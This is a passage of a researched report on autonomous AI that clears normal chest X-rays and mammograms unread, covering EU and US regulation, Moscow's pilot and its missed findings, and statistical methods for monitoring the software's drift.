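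The most important duty here is human oversight, under Article 14 of the AI Act. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the text as it stood after the July 2026 changes. Makers must design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, its autonomy and where it operates.

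Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires people to check each output for only one use, remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Two competent people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The article contains no similar rule for medical images, which suggests that supervising the system is enough.

The law requires that people be able to override the system "in any particular situation", but only "as appropriate and proportionate". The more natural interpretation seems to be that a hospital could comply by keeping a record of every cleared exam and letting any doctor ask a radiologist to read one. A stricter reading is arguable, because nobody can correct a wrong report on an exam that nobody has looked at, and courts could eventually reject the more lenient interpretation.

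Automatic monitoring alone would not be enough under either interpretation, because Article 14 requires oversight by people. ATMON can raise an alarm and return a site to full reading, but someone must still understand the alarm and have the authority to act on it. A programme that bought the software would need to decide who.

Other articles of the Act will require makers to state the software's accuracy in its instructions and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups of patients. This would give hospitals some of the information that Class IIb does not, such as whether a product had been tested mainly on healthy people. But the instructions go to buyers, and the Act does not set a minimum accuracy for clearing exams.

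### When the oversight duty begins

None of these duties applies to medical devices yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2027, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amends the AI Act, postponed them to 2 August 2028. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). When Vara announced its certificate five weeks later, the oversight duty was still almost two years away. The Next Web fairly calls the company "early rather than compliant". MedTech Dive's statement that ATMON helped Vara meet the requirement could wrongly suggest that the duty was already in force.

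ChestLink and Vara may not have to comply even in August 2028, because systems already on the market by then have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. If a system is meant for public authorities, its maker and users must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. That could cover many public hospitals and screening programmes, but a private clinic might go on using an older version without meeting the duty. Makers tend to update their software often, so whether a system has to comply would depend largely on whether retraining a model counts as a significant change.

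The European Commission could also narrow the duty before it takes effect. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lets the Commission limit some of the Act's requirements, including human oversight, where device law already gives at least equivalent protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which requirements, and it may not lower the overall level of protection.

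A separate reform of the MDR, which the Commission proposed in December 2025, could go further by making device law the main framework for medical AI, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026). TÜV-Verband warns in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that the reform could take medical devices out of the AI Act. The association represents German testing companies, which have a commercial interest in more testing, but the risk is real because the reform could move medical devices to a part of the Act's list where Article 14 does not apply directly. The European Parliament was due to vote on the reform in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

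### The position in the United States

As of early December 2026, the FDA does not appear to have authorised any software to clear chest X-rays or mammograms with no human read. RT Medical states this for mammograms and adds that Vara's software is not available in the US. The evidence is less direct for chest X-rays, but the products the FDA has authorised work alongside a radiologist.

The FDA wrote that software in its category for marking suspicious areas on medical images "is not intended to replace the review by a qualified radiologist", according to AuntMinnie's *FDA finalizes easier rules for CADe software*. A company authorised in this category could not use that authorisation to sell software that reports images with no human read.

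Researchers tested Qure.ai's qXR software on visa applicants in the UAE. The magazine DAIC (2026) reported in February that the FDA had cleared a related product, qXR-Detect, which marks possible abnormalities and helps the radiologist see why it raised an alert. The company described it as a tool for use alongside ordinary interpretation.

Recent mammography software does not report normal mammograms without a human read either. According to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears DeepHealth's AI that Can Predict Five-Year Breast Cancer Risk* (2026), DeepHealth announced on 24 November 2026 that the FDA had cleared a product that estimates a woman's five-year risk of breast cancer from a three-dimensional mammogram, which is different from reporting that the current mammogram is normal.

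Most devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. AI that reports X-rays or mammograms with no human read has no obvious equivalent, so the first such product would probably need the De Novo route, which creates a new category. Later products could then claim equivalence to it. IDx-DR took the De Novo route in 2018.

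De Novo applications take longer than ordinary 510(k) applications. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* counts 86 AI devices that the FDA authorised from April to June 2026, 59 of them for radiology. Only two of the 86 were De Novos, one for neurological classification and one for assessing burns. They took 328 and 485 days, while the median 510(k) took about 170 days.

The FDA has also refused to let makers of radiology AI skip its review before sale. According to AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, one reason is that doctors may not learn a patient's true condition in time to notice that the software was wrong. With a screening mammogram, it often takes a biopsy to tell a correct alarm from a false one. Errors are even harder to notice when the software reports the exam as normal, because the woman has no biopsy and the first sign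 of a mistake may be a lump a year later.

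## Where normal exams are actually left unread

A CE mark allows a company to sell software that reports exams with no human read. Whether a hospital may use the software that way depends on other laws and professional rules, which specify who may report an X-ray and how many people must read a mammogram.

The three AI products in Moscow's chest X-ray pilot had Russian medical device registrations from 2021 and 2022, but the pilot still needed a city decree, issued in April 2024, to set it up as an official experiment. Bazhin, Vasilev and Vladzymyrskyy (Бажин, Васильев and Владзимирский, 2025) list the registrations and the decree in *Анализ ошибок автоматической сортировки профилактических исследований грудной клетки*, an analysis of the software's errors.

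### How Moscow's pilot worked

From May 2024, software in Moscow sorted chest X-rays and fluorographies, mostly from preventive check-ups, into normal and abnormal. Normal reports went straight to the patient's record, and all other exams went to the city's reference centre, where a radiologist had 24 hours to report them. Compulsory health insurance paid for the software at a special rate, according to India Education Diary.

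Until September, specialists from the Kasatkin Clinic, part of the Russian Medical Academy for Continuing Professional Education, were to review the AI's reports and add their own. According to www1.ru's *В поликлиниках Москвы расшифровки рентгеновских снимков доверят ИИ* (2024), Moscow then planned to drop the doctors if the software made no errors. India Education Diary reports only that the city would consider a permanent scheme if the pilot succeeded.

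The software made errors, so the pilot failed the first condition. Whether it met the second depends on how many errors, and what kinds, the city was willing to accept.

### What the software missed

*Autonomous artificial intelligence for sorting results of preventive radiological examinations* (Vasilev et al., 2025) reports the results. The researchers had set all three products to a sensitivity of 100%, with no minimum for specificity. Between May and September 2024, the products processed 575,549 exams and cleared 315,491 of them (54.8%).

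Experts found 411 abnormal exams among those the software had cleared and classed 290 of them as clinically significant misses under the city's rules for judging radiology reports. Vasilev reports significant misses as 0.05% of all exams, which works out to about one in 1,090 cleared exams. That rate is lower than the one in 400 at the five NHS sites and the one in 650 in Birmingham, as one would expect in a healthier group.

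| Finding in the cleared exam | Exams |
|---|---|
| **Clinically significant** | **290** |
| Hazy or white patches in the lung, often pneumonia | 188 |
| A focal shadow, such as a nodule | 78 |
| Widening of the space between the lungs | 9 |
| Fluid around the lung | 5 |
| Others, including cavities and collapsed areas | 10 |
| **Not clinically significant** | **121** |
| Healed fracture | 76 |
| Calcium deposit in the lung | 44 |
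| Enlarged heart | 1 |

Most of the missed focal shadows were no more than 10 mm across and fairly faint, but 12 were larger. Some of the patches were much larger. A 28-year-old patient had a fever, a cough that brought up phlegm, and crackling sounds in the right lung. The X-ray showed a shadow 103 mm across in that lung, but the software found nothing. The city had promised that software tuned for maximum sensitivity could detect even the smallest abnormalities.

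The software's sensitivity was 100% in earlier tests but lower on half a million new exams. At the pilot's rate, using it on all of Moscow's roughly two million chest exams a year would produce about 1,000 significant misses.

### What the patients' records showed

Two radiologists, each with more than ten years' experience, re-read all 411 exams in 2025. They also had the patients' medical histories and earlier scans, which the software had not used. For 198 of the 290 significant misses, these records contained a warning that might have prevented the error. The right-hand column of the table is calculated from their counts.

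| | Significant misses | Records contained a warning | No warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches in the lung | 188 | 180 | 8 |
| Focal shadows | 78 | 16 | 62 |
| Other findings | 24 | 2 | 22 |
| All | 290 | 198 | 92 |

Of the 188 patients with patches in the lung, 161 had signs of an acute respiratory illness. Бажин and colleagues argue that people this ill should have had a diagnostic X-ray, which would have kept them out of the automated scheme. Another 19 were having a repeat X-ray during or after treatment for patches that doctors already knew about. In nine of these cases, the software had marked the patches on the first X-ray but missed them on the later one.

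Many of these misses may have done little harm. A doctor who hears crackles in a feverish patient's chest may well treat for pneumonia regardless of the report, although a normal report could lead the doctor to wait.

The 92 misses with no warning are more worrying, because the check-up may have been the only chance to find the disease. They amount to about one in 3,400 cleared exams. Of the 92, 62 were focal shadows, which can be a sign of tuberculosis or an early tumour, but the researchers do not report how many turned out to be either.

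### Whether anyone read the cleared exams

People must have looked at cleared exams during the pilot, or nobody could have found the misses. Бажин and colleagues describe the misses as disagreements between the software and expert doctors. A later paper, *Целесообразность двойного автоматизированного просмотра результатов рентгенологических исследований* (Бажин, Васильев and colleagues, 2026), explains that a staged expert review found the misses, and that radiologists had interpreted and reported the exams as the law required.

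In the Moscow study, as in the other chest X-ray studies, a human therefore probably read the exams that the software cleared. It is less certain that someone fully read all 315,491 exams, since a "staged" review could have involved checking some more closely than others.

The experts probably also knew that the software had called the exams normal, because the plan was for them to review its reports. This could have made them more inclined to agree. Radiologists also miss findings without that influence. The review *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* cites sensitivities of 53.6% to 95.5% for radiologists reading chest X-rays. If the Moscow experts' sensitivity was in that range, the true number of significant misses was between about 300 and 540.

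It is harder to establish what happened after September 2024. In 2026, HealthManagement described the scheme as the world's first large-scale use of autonomous AI in a working health system. According to its account, which does not mention a second look, normal reports go directly to the patient's record and only abnormal exams go to a radiologist.

The researchers who evaluated the scheme write more cautiously. Vasilev concludes that the next phase should be updating the regulations to make autonomous use legitimate. The 2026 paper, submitted in September 2025, still describes putting autonomous use into practice as a decision yet to be made. Its authors work at the city institution that runs the scheme, so they should know whether doctors had stopped checking.

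None of these accounts states whether the re-reading ended. Chest X-rays are most likely to go unread by a human in Moscow, but the 315,491 exams do not prove that a city has safely gone without human reads.

The same uncertainty applies to the rest of Russia. HealthManagement reports that a national platform, MosMedAI, is extending services beyond Moscow, including autonomous sorting of chest X-rays. The platform connects more than 2,000 health facilities in 74 regions. But the article also says the final clinical decision on the platform rests entirely with a specialist.

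### Why the software cleared only half the exams

Moscow's mayor said that 99% of fluorographies show no disease, yet the software cleared only 54.8% of exams. The main reason is that an exam could show no disease and still not count as normal. The software was supposed to send a radiologist any exam with an abnormality, including the effects of old illnesses and operations, changes due to age, and features present from birth. For example, it should not clear an X-ray that shows a healed rib fracture, even if the person has no disease.

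The 99% figure may also be based only on the serious diseases that check-ups are meant to find. *Frequency of abnormal findings on chest radiographs* (Vasilev, Pestrenin and colleagues) found that 16.7% of chest X-rays were abnormal, most often because of an enlarged heart, which leaves 83.3% normal.

The high sensitivity setting accounts for much of the remaining gap. *A New Model of Organizing Mass Screening Based on Stand-Alone Artificial Intelligence* (Vasilev, Tyrov and colleagues, 2023) had proposed the scheme after an earlier test in which software set to miss nothing cleared 77.4% of normal exams. At that rate, the pilot would have cleared 64.5% of all exams if 83.3% were normal. The actual share was about ten percentage points lower, perhaps because the pilot used different products or defined normal more strictly.

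This problem is not visible in the review's results table, which counts as truly abnormal all 260,058 exams that the software did not clear, giving a specificity of 100%. If that were right, 45% of people attending mostly preventive check-ups would have had an abnormal chest X-ray, but the same review puts the usual figure at 1% to 20%. The next table shows how the results change with more realistic figures, keeping the review's count of 290 misses.

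| Share of exams assumed abnormal | Sensitivity | Normal exams cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 45%, as in the review | 99.9% | 100% |
| 16.7%, from the study of chest X-rays | 99.7% | 66% |
| 1%, from the mayor's statement | 95.0% | 55% |

If the mayor's figure is right, the software missed one in 20 people with disease. The true rate is probably lower, because some of the 290 misses would not have counted as disease under the mayor's definition. But the review's sensitivity of 99.9% is too high, because it counts a great many healthy people as detected cases of disease.

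### The same people ran, studied and reviewed the pilot

Vasilev is Moscow's chief radiologist and directs the city's Center for Diagnostics and Telemedicine, according to mos.ru's *NNs process 13 million tests for Moscow’s radiologists*. The Center was responsible for the quality of the AI service during the pilot. It also runs the clinical trials that AI products need for registration and develops Russia's national standards for medical AI.

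Seven of the study's 11 authors work at the Center, and the other four come from the academy whose clinic was to re-read the exams. Involving a second institution is better than having the Center check its own work, but the academy's staff then co-wrote the paper with the Center's and declared the scheme effective.

Four people, including Vasilev, co-wrote both the study and the January 2026 review. The review rates the study as having a low risk of bias, calls the experiment successful and treats its 54.8% as the benchmark for others. None of this is evidence of misconduct. The later papers describe the errors fairly frankly and include pictures of shadows that the software missed. But nobody independent of the programme appears to have published an audit of it, and the review cannot replace one.

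The review also cites an experiment on 209,497 exams where the AI had a miss rate of 0.04%, compared with 8.6% for radiologists. This comparison has the same flaw as the one between ChestLink and the Danish reports, because the software cleared only 56% of the exams and could leave all the difficult ones uncleared.

### A second AI system for every exam

As a remedy, the Center proposes borrowing double reading from breast screening. Two AI products would analyse each X-ray independently, and the exam would go to a radiologist unless both classified it as normal. In October 2024, the researchers tested this by running each of the 411 missed exams through a different product from the one that had missed it.

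The three products are anonymous in the paper. Product 3 caught 130 of the 358 exams that products 1 and 2 had missed. Product 2 caught none of the 53 exams that product 3 had missed. Overall, a second product would have caught 32% of all misses and 26% of the significant ones.

Bazhin and colleagues conclude that product 2 was completely ineffective as a second reader, but they tested it only on exams that product 3 had already failed on, which may have been the hardest in the set. A fair comparison would require running all the products on the same exams.

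The second product did worst on focal shadows, where it was most needed. It caught 11 of the 78 (14%), compared with 27% of the patches in the lung. Patients' records had contained a warning for only 16 of the 78 focal shadows.

After the second read, 216 of the 290 significant misses remained. Yet four of the test's five authors also wrote the review, published 15 months later, in which they expect two AI systems to "completely mitigate clinically significant errors".

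Under the proposal, the software would also clear fewer exams, because either product could send an exam to a radiologist. The researchers estimate that sorting efficiency could fall by 15% to 20%. If this means 15% to 20% of the cleared exams, radiologists would have to read another 47,000 to 63,000 exams to avoid 74 significant misses, or about 640 to 850 exams per miss avoided. This safeguard would be reasonably efficient, because reading all the cleared exams took about 1,090 reads to find each significant miss.

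If the estimate is instead in percentage points of all exams, radiologists would have to read roughly 1,170 to 1,560 exams for each miss. In that case, the city would do better to have them read a random sample of the cleared exams.

The financial estimate may also be too favourable. According to the review, the pilot cut costs by 43.7%, and adding a second AI system would reduce the saving only to 40.4%. The difference seems to cover only the extra software fee. If 15% to 20% fewer exams were cleared, the saving might be nearer 30%.

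Keeping ill patients out of the scheme looks like a better first step. It could have prevented up to 161 significant misses, more than twice as many as the second AI system could have. It would probably also add far fewer human reads, since few people at a check-up have a fever and crackles in the chest. But it depends on doctors choosing the right kind of exam, which they had failed to do for these patients. It also wouldn't help with the focal shadows, so a programme might need both measures.

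### The argument for accepting some misses

The Moscow researchers do not claim that autonomous sorting can be error-free. Бажин and colleagues object to two stereotypes, that medical staff are always right and that AI must therefore always be right too. They say that about a third of radiological exams in Russia are preventive and that the country is short of radiologists. They argue that time spent confirming that healthy people are healthy makes advanced scans harder to get and leaves radiologists stagnating and burnt out.

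They conclude that decisions about the scheme should put the public benefit first. This argument is serious because a patient who waits weeks for a CT scan can also come to harm, and a count of abnormalities missed on X-rays does not include that harm. But it requires evidence that the time saved goes to these patients. The pilot measured the reduction in reading and cost, and the published results do not show whether anyone got a scan sooner.

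The researchers also write that the treating doctor would play a larger role in interpreting normal results, and they suggest sending exams back to a radiologist when the result does not fit the symptoms. This could work for someone who sees a doctor because of a cough, but a person who feels well and receives a normal report in an electronic record has little reason to ask for a second opinion.

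### ChestLink in Leiden and elsewhere in Europe

As of early December 2026, no published account describes a European hospital running ChestLink with no human read. Oxipit had expected such use to begin in early 2023. There are probably few or no such hospitals, because Oxipit would have a strong commercial reason to announce one, though a hospital could be using the software this way without publicity.

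The university hospital in Leiden still has a doctor validate each of ChestLink's results, citing Dutch law and the EU AI Act as its reasons. The Act is currently the weaker reason, because its oversight duty will not apply to medical devices until August 2028 and does not seem to require a person to check every report. Even if the EU relaxed the Act, Leiden would still have to satisfy Dutch law.

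Validation also removes much of the benefit, because a doctor still has to open every exam that ChestLink clears. The check might be quicker than an ordinary read, but a doctor who hurries because the software has marked an exam normal is less likely to catch its mistakes.

### The United Kingdom

In the UK, the main obstacle is the law on medical radiation. The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations, or IR(ME)R, require a recorded clinical evaluation of each exposure, and Nash and colleagues explain that a human has to sign it.

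Better accuracy alone would not remove this obstacle, because a person would still have to sign the report.

British studies have kept a human involved. The red dot study came close to autonomous reporting, because a GP could in principle have acted on the software's report in the hours before a radiologist checked it.

UK data protection law gives people the right to contest significant decisions that a computer makes alone, and to ask for a person to intervene. A normal X-ray report may not count as such a decision, because the doctor who requested the X-ray still decides what to do next. But a normal report often ends the investigation, so a hospital would be wise to assume that the right applies. It could comply fairly cheaply by telling patients that software wrote the report and having a radiologist read the exam of anyone who objects.

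### Germany

Vara's September 2026 certificate does not change the German practice of having two radiologists read each mammogram. The screening programme would need new guidelines before it could leave cleared exams unread.

German screening could change in smaller steps. Vara's 2025 certificate covers software that replaces one of the two readers. This would also depart from the present rules, but a radiologist would still look at every mammogram, which the public might find easier to accept. However, replacing the second reader on every exam could lead to more missed cancers than having software clear the lowest-scoring exams and keeping two radiologists for the rest.

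## How errors can be found when no one reads the cleared exams

*How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (Chow, Lee and Wu, 2025) drew on interviews with 16 radiologists in Europe and the US and found that the most common way to check imaging AI was to go back and compare its results with radiologists' reports by hand. Cleared exams can't be checked this way because they have no radiologist's report. A hospital that stops reading them loses its routine record of the software's mistakes, as well as the protection the human read gave patients.

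That record matters because software that worked well at first can get worse, which engineers call *drift*. Nash and colleagues list changes in patients, imaging machines and diagnostic criteria among the causes. The software changes too. During the 20 months of PRAIM, Vara updated its product ten times and the underlying AI models three times, according to Eisemann and colleagues. If an update made the software miss more disease, radiologists would not see this directly in the exams they still read, because all the misses would be among the cleared ones.

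### Re-reading a random sample

Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists report a random sample of the X-rays the software has classified as normal. This is the closest substitute for the old check and measures the miss rate directly, but significant misses are rare.

Suppose a hospital clears 5,000 chest X-rays a year and re-reads 5% of them, or 250. If 0.15% of cleared exams contain a clinically significant miss, roughly the rate the Birmingham study of ChestLink found, there would be seven or eight misses among the 5,000 exams and an average of 0.4 in the sample. The audit would find no misses in about two years out of three. If the miss rate doubled, it would still find none in nearly half of all years. Finding one miss would be only weak evidence that the rate had risen, since the audit would find at least one in about three years out of ten at the normal rate.

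To detect a doubling of the miss rate, the hospital needs enough re-reads for the old and new rates to produce clearly different numbers of misses. With 5,000 re-reads, it would expect 7.5 misses at the old rate and 15 at the new one. If it treated 13 or more misses as an alarm, it would have about a 4% chance of a false alarm and a 73% chance of catching a real doubling. But the hospital clears only 5,000 exams a year, and if it re-read 250 of them each year, it would take 20 years to reach 5,000 re-reads.

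Detecting a larger rise takes far fewer re-reads. In each row of this table, the chance of a false alarm is roughly 5% and the chance of catching the rise is at least 73%.

| Rise in the miss rate | Re-reads needed | Misses that trigger the alarm | Time at 250 re-reads a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 0.15% to 1.5% | 250 | 2 | 1 year |
| From 0.15% to 0.75% | 550 | 3 | About 2 years |
| From 0.15% to 0.45% | 1,750 | 6 | 7 years |
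| From 0.15% to 0.30% | 5,000 | 13 | 20 years |

A 5% audit is therefore worth having to catch a gross fault, such as a wrongly set threshold, but it cannot show that the software is still as good as it was. Twenty such hospitals could pool their results to reach 5,000 re-reads a year, which would reveal a decline that affected all of them, such as one caused by a bad update. But if the miss rate doubled at only one of the twenty, the pooled rate would rise by 5%.

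In *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), the Royal College of Radiologists leaves the size and frequency of audits to each department but encourages them to share their findings. For AI that clears normal exams, a national body would be better placed to set the sample size, because few hospitals could collect enough re-reads on their own.

Mammography needs even larger samples. At PRAIM's rate of one cancer in about 5,800 tagged exams, a programme would have to re-read about 44,000 cleared exams to expect 7.5 cancers. At 39 seconds per exam, the mean for tagged exams in PRAIM, one radiologist would need about 470 hours.

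These figures also assume that the person re-reading finds every abnormality. A radiologist who knows that the software called an exam normal may be too ready to agree. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, asked eight readers at two NHS trusts to accept or reject AI results on chest X-rays over three months. At one trust, the readers' agreement with the software rose from about 70% to a little over 80%, as estimated by the study's statistical model. At the other, it did not rise. The study had no independent check on which results were correct, so the readers may have learned when the software was right. Still, a hospital would do better to mix the sampled exams into the ordinary worklist without marking them as cleared by the software.

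### Choosing which exams to re-read

A site could find more misses per re-read by choosing exams that are more likely to contain one, such as those that scored just below the threshold. It could also use different software to pick them. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, software compared 25,104 X-rays with their reports and flagged 5,289 apparent discrepancies. A radiologist working with the vendor reviewed these and sent 47 back to the hospitals, whose radiologists confirmed 35 as relevant misses, including 25 lung nodules.

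That is about 150 reviews for each confirmed miss, compared with about 670 for random re-reading at a miss rate of 0.15%. The comparison is rough because the software was checking radiologists' reports at two hospitals, one of them a cancer centre. A second product may overlook the same things as the first, as happened with most of the significant misses in Moscow's test. AuntMinnieEurope's *Ethical AI in radiology* (2026) also reports a warning from the European radiology congress that AI used for quality assurance is itself high-risk and needs monitoring.

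Targeted re-reading helps find individual patients whose disease the software missed and shows what kinds of disease it misses. It does not give the overall miss rate unless the site also re-reads a random sample of the remaining cleared exams. If a new X-ray machine caused obvious disease to score far below the threshold, targeted re-reading would not find those misses because it covers only exams that scored near the threshold.

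### Later diagnoses and incident reports

The Royal College of Radiologists would ideally compare the software with pathology results or the patient's eventual outcome. A hospital could search its records for people who had a CT scan or a cancer diagnosis soon after a cleared chest X-ray, then look at the X-ray again. This can reveal disease that a second look at the same image would not have shown. But people get a CT scan because a doctor is still worried, so the search would mostly find patients with symptoms and miss those who felt well and accepted a normal result.

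Screening programmes can link their records to a cancer registry, which covers nearly everyone, but interval cancers take two to three years to collect. By then, a programme might well be using a different version of the software.

The number of cancers to count is also small. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, used a registry to look for cancers diagnosed within a year of 22,673 Swiss screening exams that had not led to a diagnosis, and found 15. A programme of that size could not reliably detect a doubling in the few cancers that followed cleared exams.

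Incident reports are quicker when someone makes them. A doctor who discovers a tumour and sees that an earlier X-ray was reported as normal can tell the hospital that day. In the UK, staff can also report it to the medicines and devices regulator through its Yellow Card scheme, without going through the vendor. Nash and colleagues expect these reports not to be enough, because people rarely report problems with medical devices. In the example above, if one miss in ten led to a report, the hospital would receive less than one a year. Reports are still the best source of detail about harm, and hospitals using the same product might together see a pattern that none could see alone.

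### Signals that need no human read

A hospital can monitor the software's output every day even without knowing which results are right. The simplest measure is the share of exams the software clears. If that share has been about half for months and suddenly rises to two-thirds, something has changed.

The cleared share also varies by chance, so engineers often use a *cumulative sum* chart, or CUSUM. Each day, the chart takes the cleared share, subtracts its usual level and a small allowance, and adds the result to a running total that cannot fall below zero. Ordinary ups and downs mostly cancel out, but a lasting rise increases the total until the total crosses a limit. A second total can track falls in the share.

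In *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis*, Prathapan, Samala and colleagues (2026) tested a chart that tracks the share of negative results from breast cancer software, using mammograms from Emory University. The chart detected a sudden change of 1.5 times the share's normal variation after five days on average, with about 293 days between false alarms. Smaller changes take longer to detect. At a site that screens 40 women a day and clears 57% of their exams, chance alone would move the daily share by about eight percentage points either way, so a change 1.5 times as large would be a rise from 57% to about 69%.

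An AI's output can change a lot when the imaging machine or its software changes. The Royal College of Radiologists describes a site where a routine upgrade to the mammography system tripled the share of exams that the AI flagged for recall, to nearly 50%. With software that clears exams, an upgrade like this would mainly waste radiologists' time. An upgrade that lowered the AI's scores would be dangerous, because exams showing cancer could fall below the threshold and be cleared unread.

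Blum and colleagues found scores that low on one kind of machine. They ran ProFound AI, iCAD's mammography product, on exams from three models of machine and used the same threshold for all of them.

| | Siemens | GE | Philips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median score (out of 100) | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Exams at or above the threshold | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.0% |
| Screen-detected cancers below it | 2 of 62 | 2 of 20 | 12 of 33 |

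The threshold was meant for flagging suspicious exams, and a threshold for clearing exams would be lower. But a site that replaced a Siemens machine with the Philips one would probably have seen the share of low scores jump within days, while a site that had always used the Philips machine would have seen nothing unusual, because low scores were normal there. Giving the Philips machine its own threshold helped only partly, because 8 of the 33 cancers imaged on it still scored below that threshold. The researchers suggest that some machines may be unsuitable for the AI.

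Software can also check whether the images look unusual. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) simulated a facility that took 100 chest X-rays a day, where the share of unsuitable images rose from at most 1% to between 2% and 4%. A CUSUM chart detected the change after one day. It also quickly detected children's X-rays mixed in with adults'. Luis and colleagues looked for unusual images among 898 real X-rays and found 78, most of which had quality problems such as poor positioning.

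Monitoring for unusual batches of images can raise false alarms and miss drops in accuracy. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) tested an overall drift score for chest X-rays. When the score was above its alarm level, the software's accuracy at detecting an enlarged heart stayed near its original level only 5% of the time. Accuracy for pneumothorax never left its normal range. When the score was below the alarm level, accuracy for an enlarged heart was still out of range 29% of the time.

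None of these signals would reveal a modest rise in misses. In the earlier example, doubling the miss rate means clearing another seven or eight abnormal exams a year, which raises the number of cleared exams by 0.15%. Indirect signals can prompt a hospital to re-read exams but cannot replace re-reading.

When the software is updated, a programme can also test the new version on a fixed set of exams with known outcomes. *Monitoring AI software updates in mammography* used PERFORMS, a British scheme that tests people who read mammograms, to compare two consecutive versions of a commercial product with each other and with more than 1,200 human readers. A test like this can catch a bad update before it reaches patients, but it can't detect a problem with a particular clinic's machine.

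### How ATMON works

Vara's autonomous certificate rests partly on ATMON, a monitoring system that combines several of these signals. ATMON first sets a separate threshold for each site. Blum and colleagues' results show why using one threshold for every site would be risky. A site with two kinds of machine might need two thresholds, and Vara does not explain how ATMON handles that.

Once the site is running, ATMON tracks the cancer detection rate, the recall rate, changes in mammography hardware, the health of the system and what Vara calls daily performance signals. If any signal moves outside its limits, ATMON returns the site to full radiologist reading.

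The signals respond at very different speeds. The times in this table are estimates based on the studies above, not Vara's figures. Vara does not list interval cancers among ATMON's signals.

| Signal | Likely response time | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| New machine or software version | Same day | A possible cause of errors |
| Cleared share and scores | Days to weeks | A large shift in the software's output |
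| Recall rate | Weeks | A change in what reaches radiologists or how they judge it |
| Cancer detection rate | Months | A large loss of cancers |
| Interval cancers | Two to three years | Cancers that the software or radiologists missed |

At a single site, the cancer detection rate varies too much by chance to reveal a moderate rise in missed cancers. The median site in PRAIM screened about 24,000 women a year and would find about 150 cancers, a number that typically varies by about 12 through chance alone. At the cautious miss rate estimated from PRAIM, the AI would miss about three cancers a year there among the exams it cleared. If that rate doubled, it would miss about three more.

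Returning to full reading is a good response to an alarm because it protects the next patients, and radiologists' reports on the exams the software would have cleared can show whether the alarm was justified. But it does not help women whose exams the software cleared before the alarm. A site of this size would clear about 270 exams in five working days, and one radiologist could re-read them in about three hours. Vara has not said whether ATMON triggers this re-reading.

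The company has also not published the limits, the usual delay before an alarm, the number of false alarms, or whether radiologists routinely re-read any cleared exams. Without this information, a screening programme cannot tell whether ATMON would catch a doubling of missed cancers or only a breakdown.

Vara could answer much of this from its own data, because it offers ATMON to all its customers, including sites where radiologists still read every exam. Over a year or two, the company could check whether ATMON's alarms at those sites coincided with rises in the number of cancers radiologists found in exams the software had tagged as normal. It would be better for independent researchers to do this, since Vara sells both the software and the monitor.

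Another company, Lunit, has introduced a product that tracks how its mammography software performs and how a site's screening results change over time, according to Imaging Technology News' *Lunit Introduces AI Monitoring to Aid Breast Imaging Programs* (2026).

### Effects on radiologists and trainees

Taking away the easiest exams leaves radiologists with a harder worklist. Nash and colleagues expect this to cause more fatigue and possibly more errors. They also worry that radiologists who see fewer normal exams will lose their sense of what normal looks like and start to call too many or too few exams abnormal.

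There is some evidence that the remaining exams take longer to read. In PRAIM, radiologists using Vara's viewer spent about a third longer on exams without a normal tag than they averaged across all exams.

The loss of normal exams may be smaller than feared, because radiologists would still read many of them. In the Danish study of Annalise's software, clearing exams at the 99.0% setting would have reduced the normal share of the radiologists' worklist from 37% to 24%. In PRAIM, more than 98% of the women left in the worklist after the tagged exams were cleared would still have had no cancer found. But the software would remove the plainest normal exams, and beginners may learn the most from those.

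Reading fewer normal exams could even help radiologists catch abnormalities. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* argues that spending most of the day on normal X-rays may itself make radiologists more likely to miss something. Both arguments are plausible, but studies that simulate clearing exams usually cannot test either. The simulation RSNA describes, for example, assumes that radiologists read the remaining exams exactly as before, and RSNA says studies of real readers are needed.

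No published study appears to have measured whether radiologists lose calibration, or trainees learn less, after software takes over normal exams. The Córdoba trial comes closest. Its recall rate was 14.8% higher with low-risk exams unread, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). Radiologists might recall more women when the exams they see are more suspicious overall, but these radiologists also had AI support on every exam they read, and the trial cannot separate the two effects.

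Nash and colleagues propose more frequent breaks for radiologists, a mixed worklist and a random allocation of normal exams. Trainees could have teaching lists of normal X-rays or give a second report on exams that the software has cleared. Some of these measures would also audit the software, since a radiologist who reads a cleared exam that isn't marked as cleared is checking the software's result while staying in practice. But auditing and staying in practice require different numbers of exams. The 250 re-reads in the earlier example come to about one per working day for the whole department, which is probably too few to keep radiologists in practice.

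Staffing could be the more serious problem. If software clears 57% of mammograms and two radiologists read each of the others, returning to double reading for every exam would immediately more than double the number of reads. If the programme has also dropped the second reader, as Vara's certificate allows, the number would more than quadruple. A programme that had let its radiologists go would have no one to take over when ATMON signalled a problem. AuntMinnieEurope's congress report raises the same concern about withdrawing AI suddenly, and mentions maintaining skills, giving notice and stepping down gradually.
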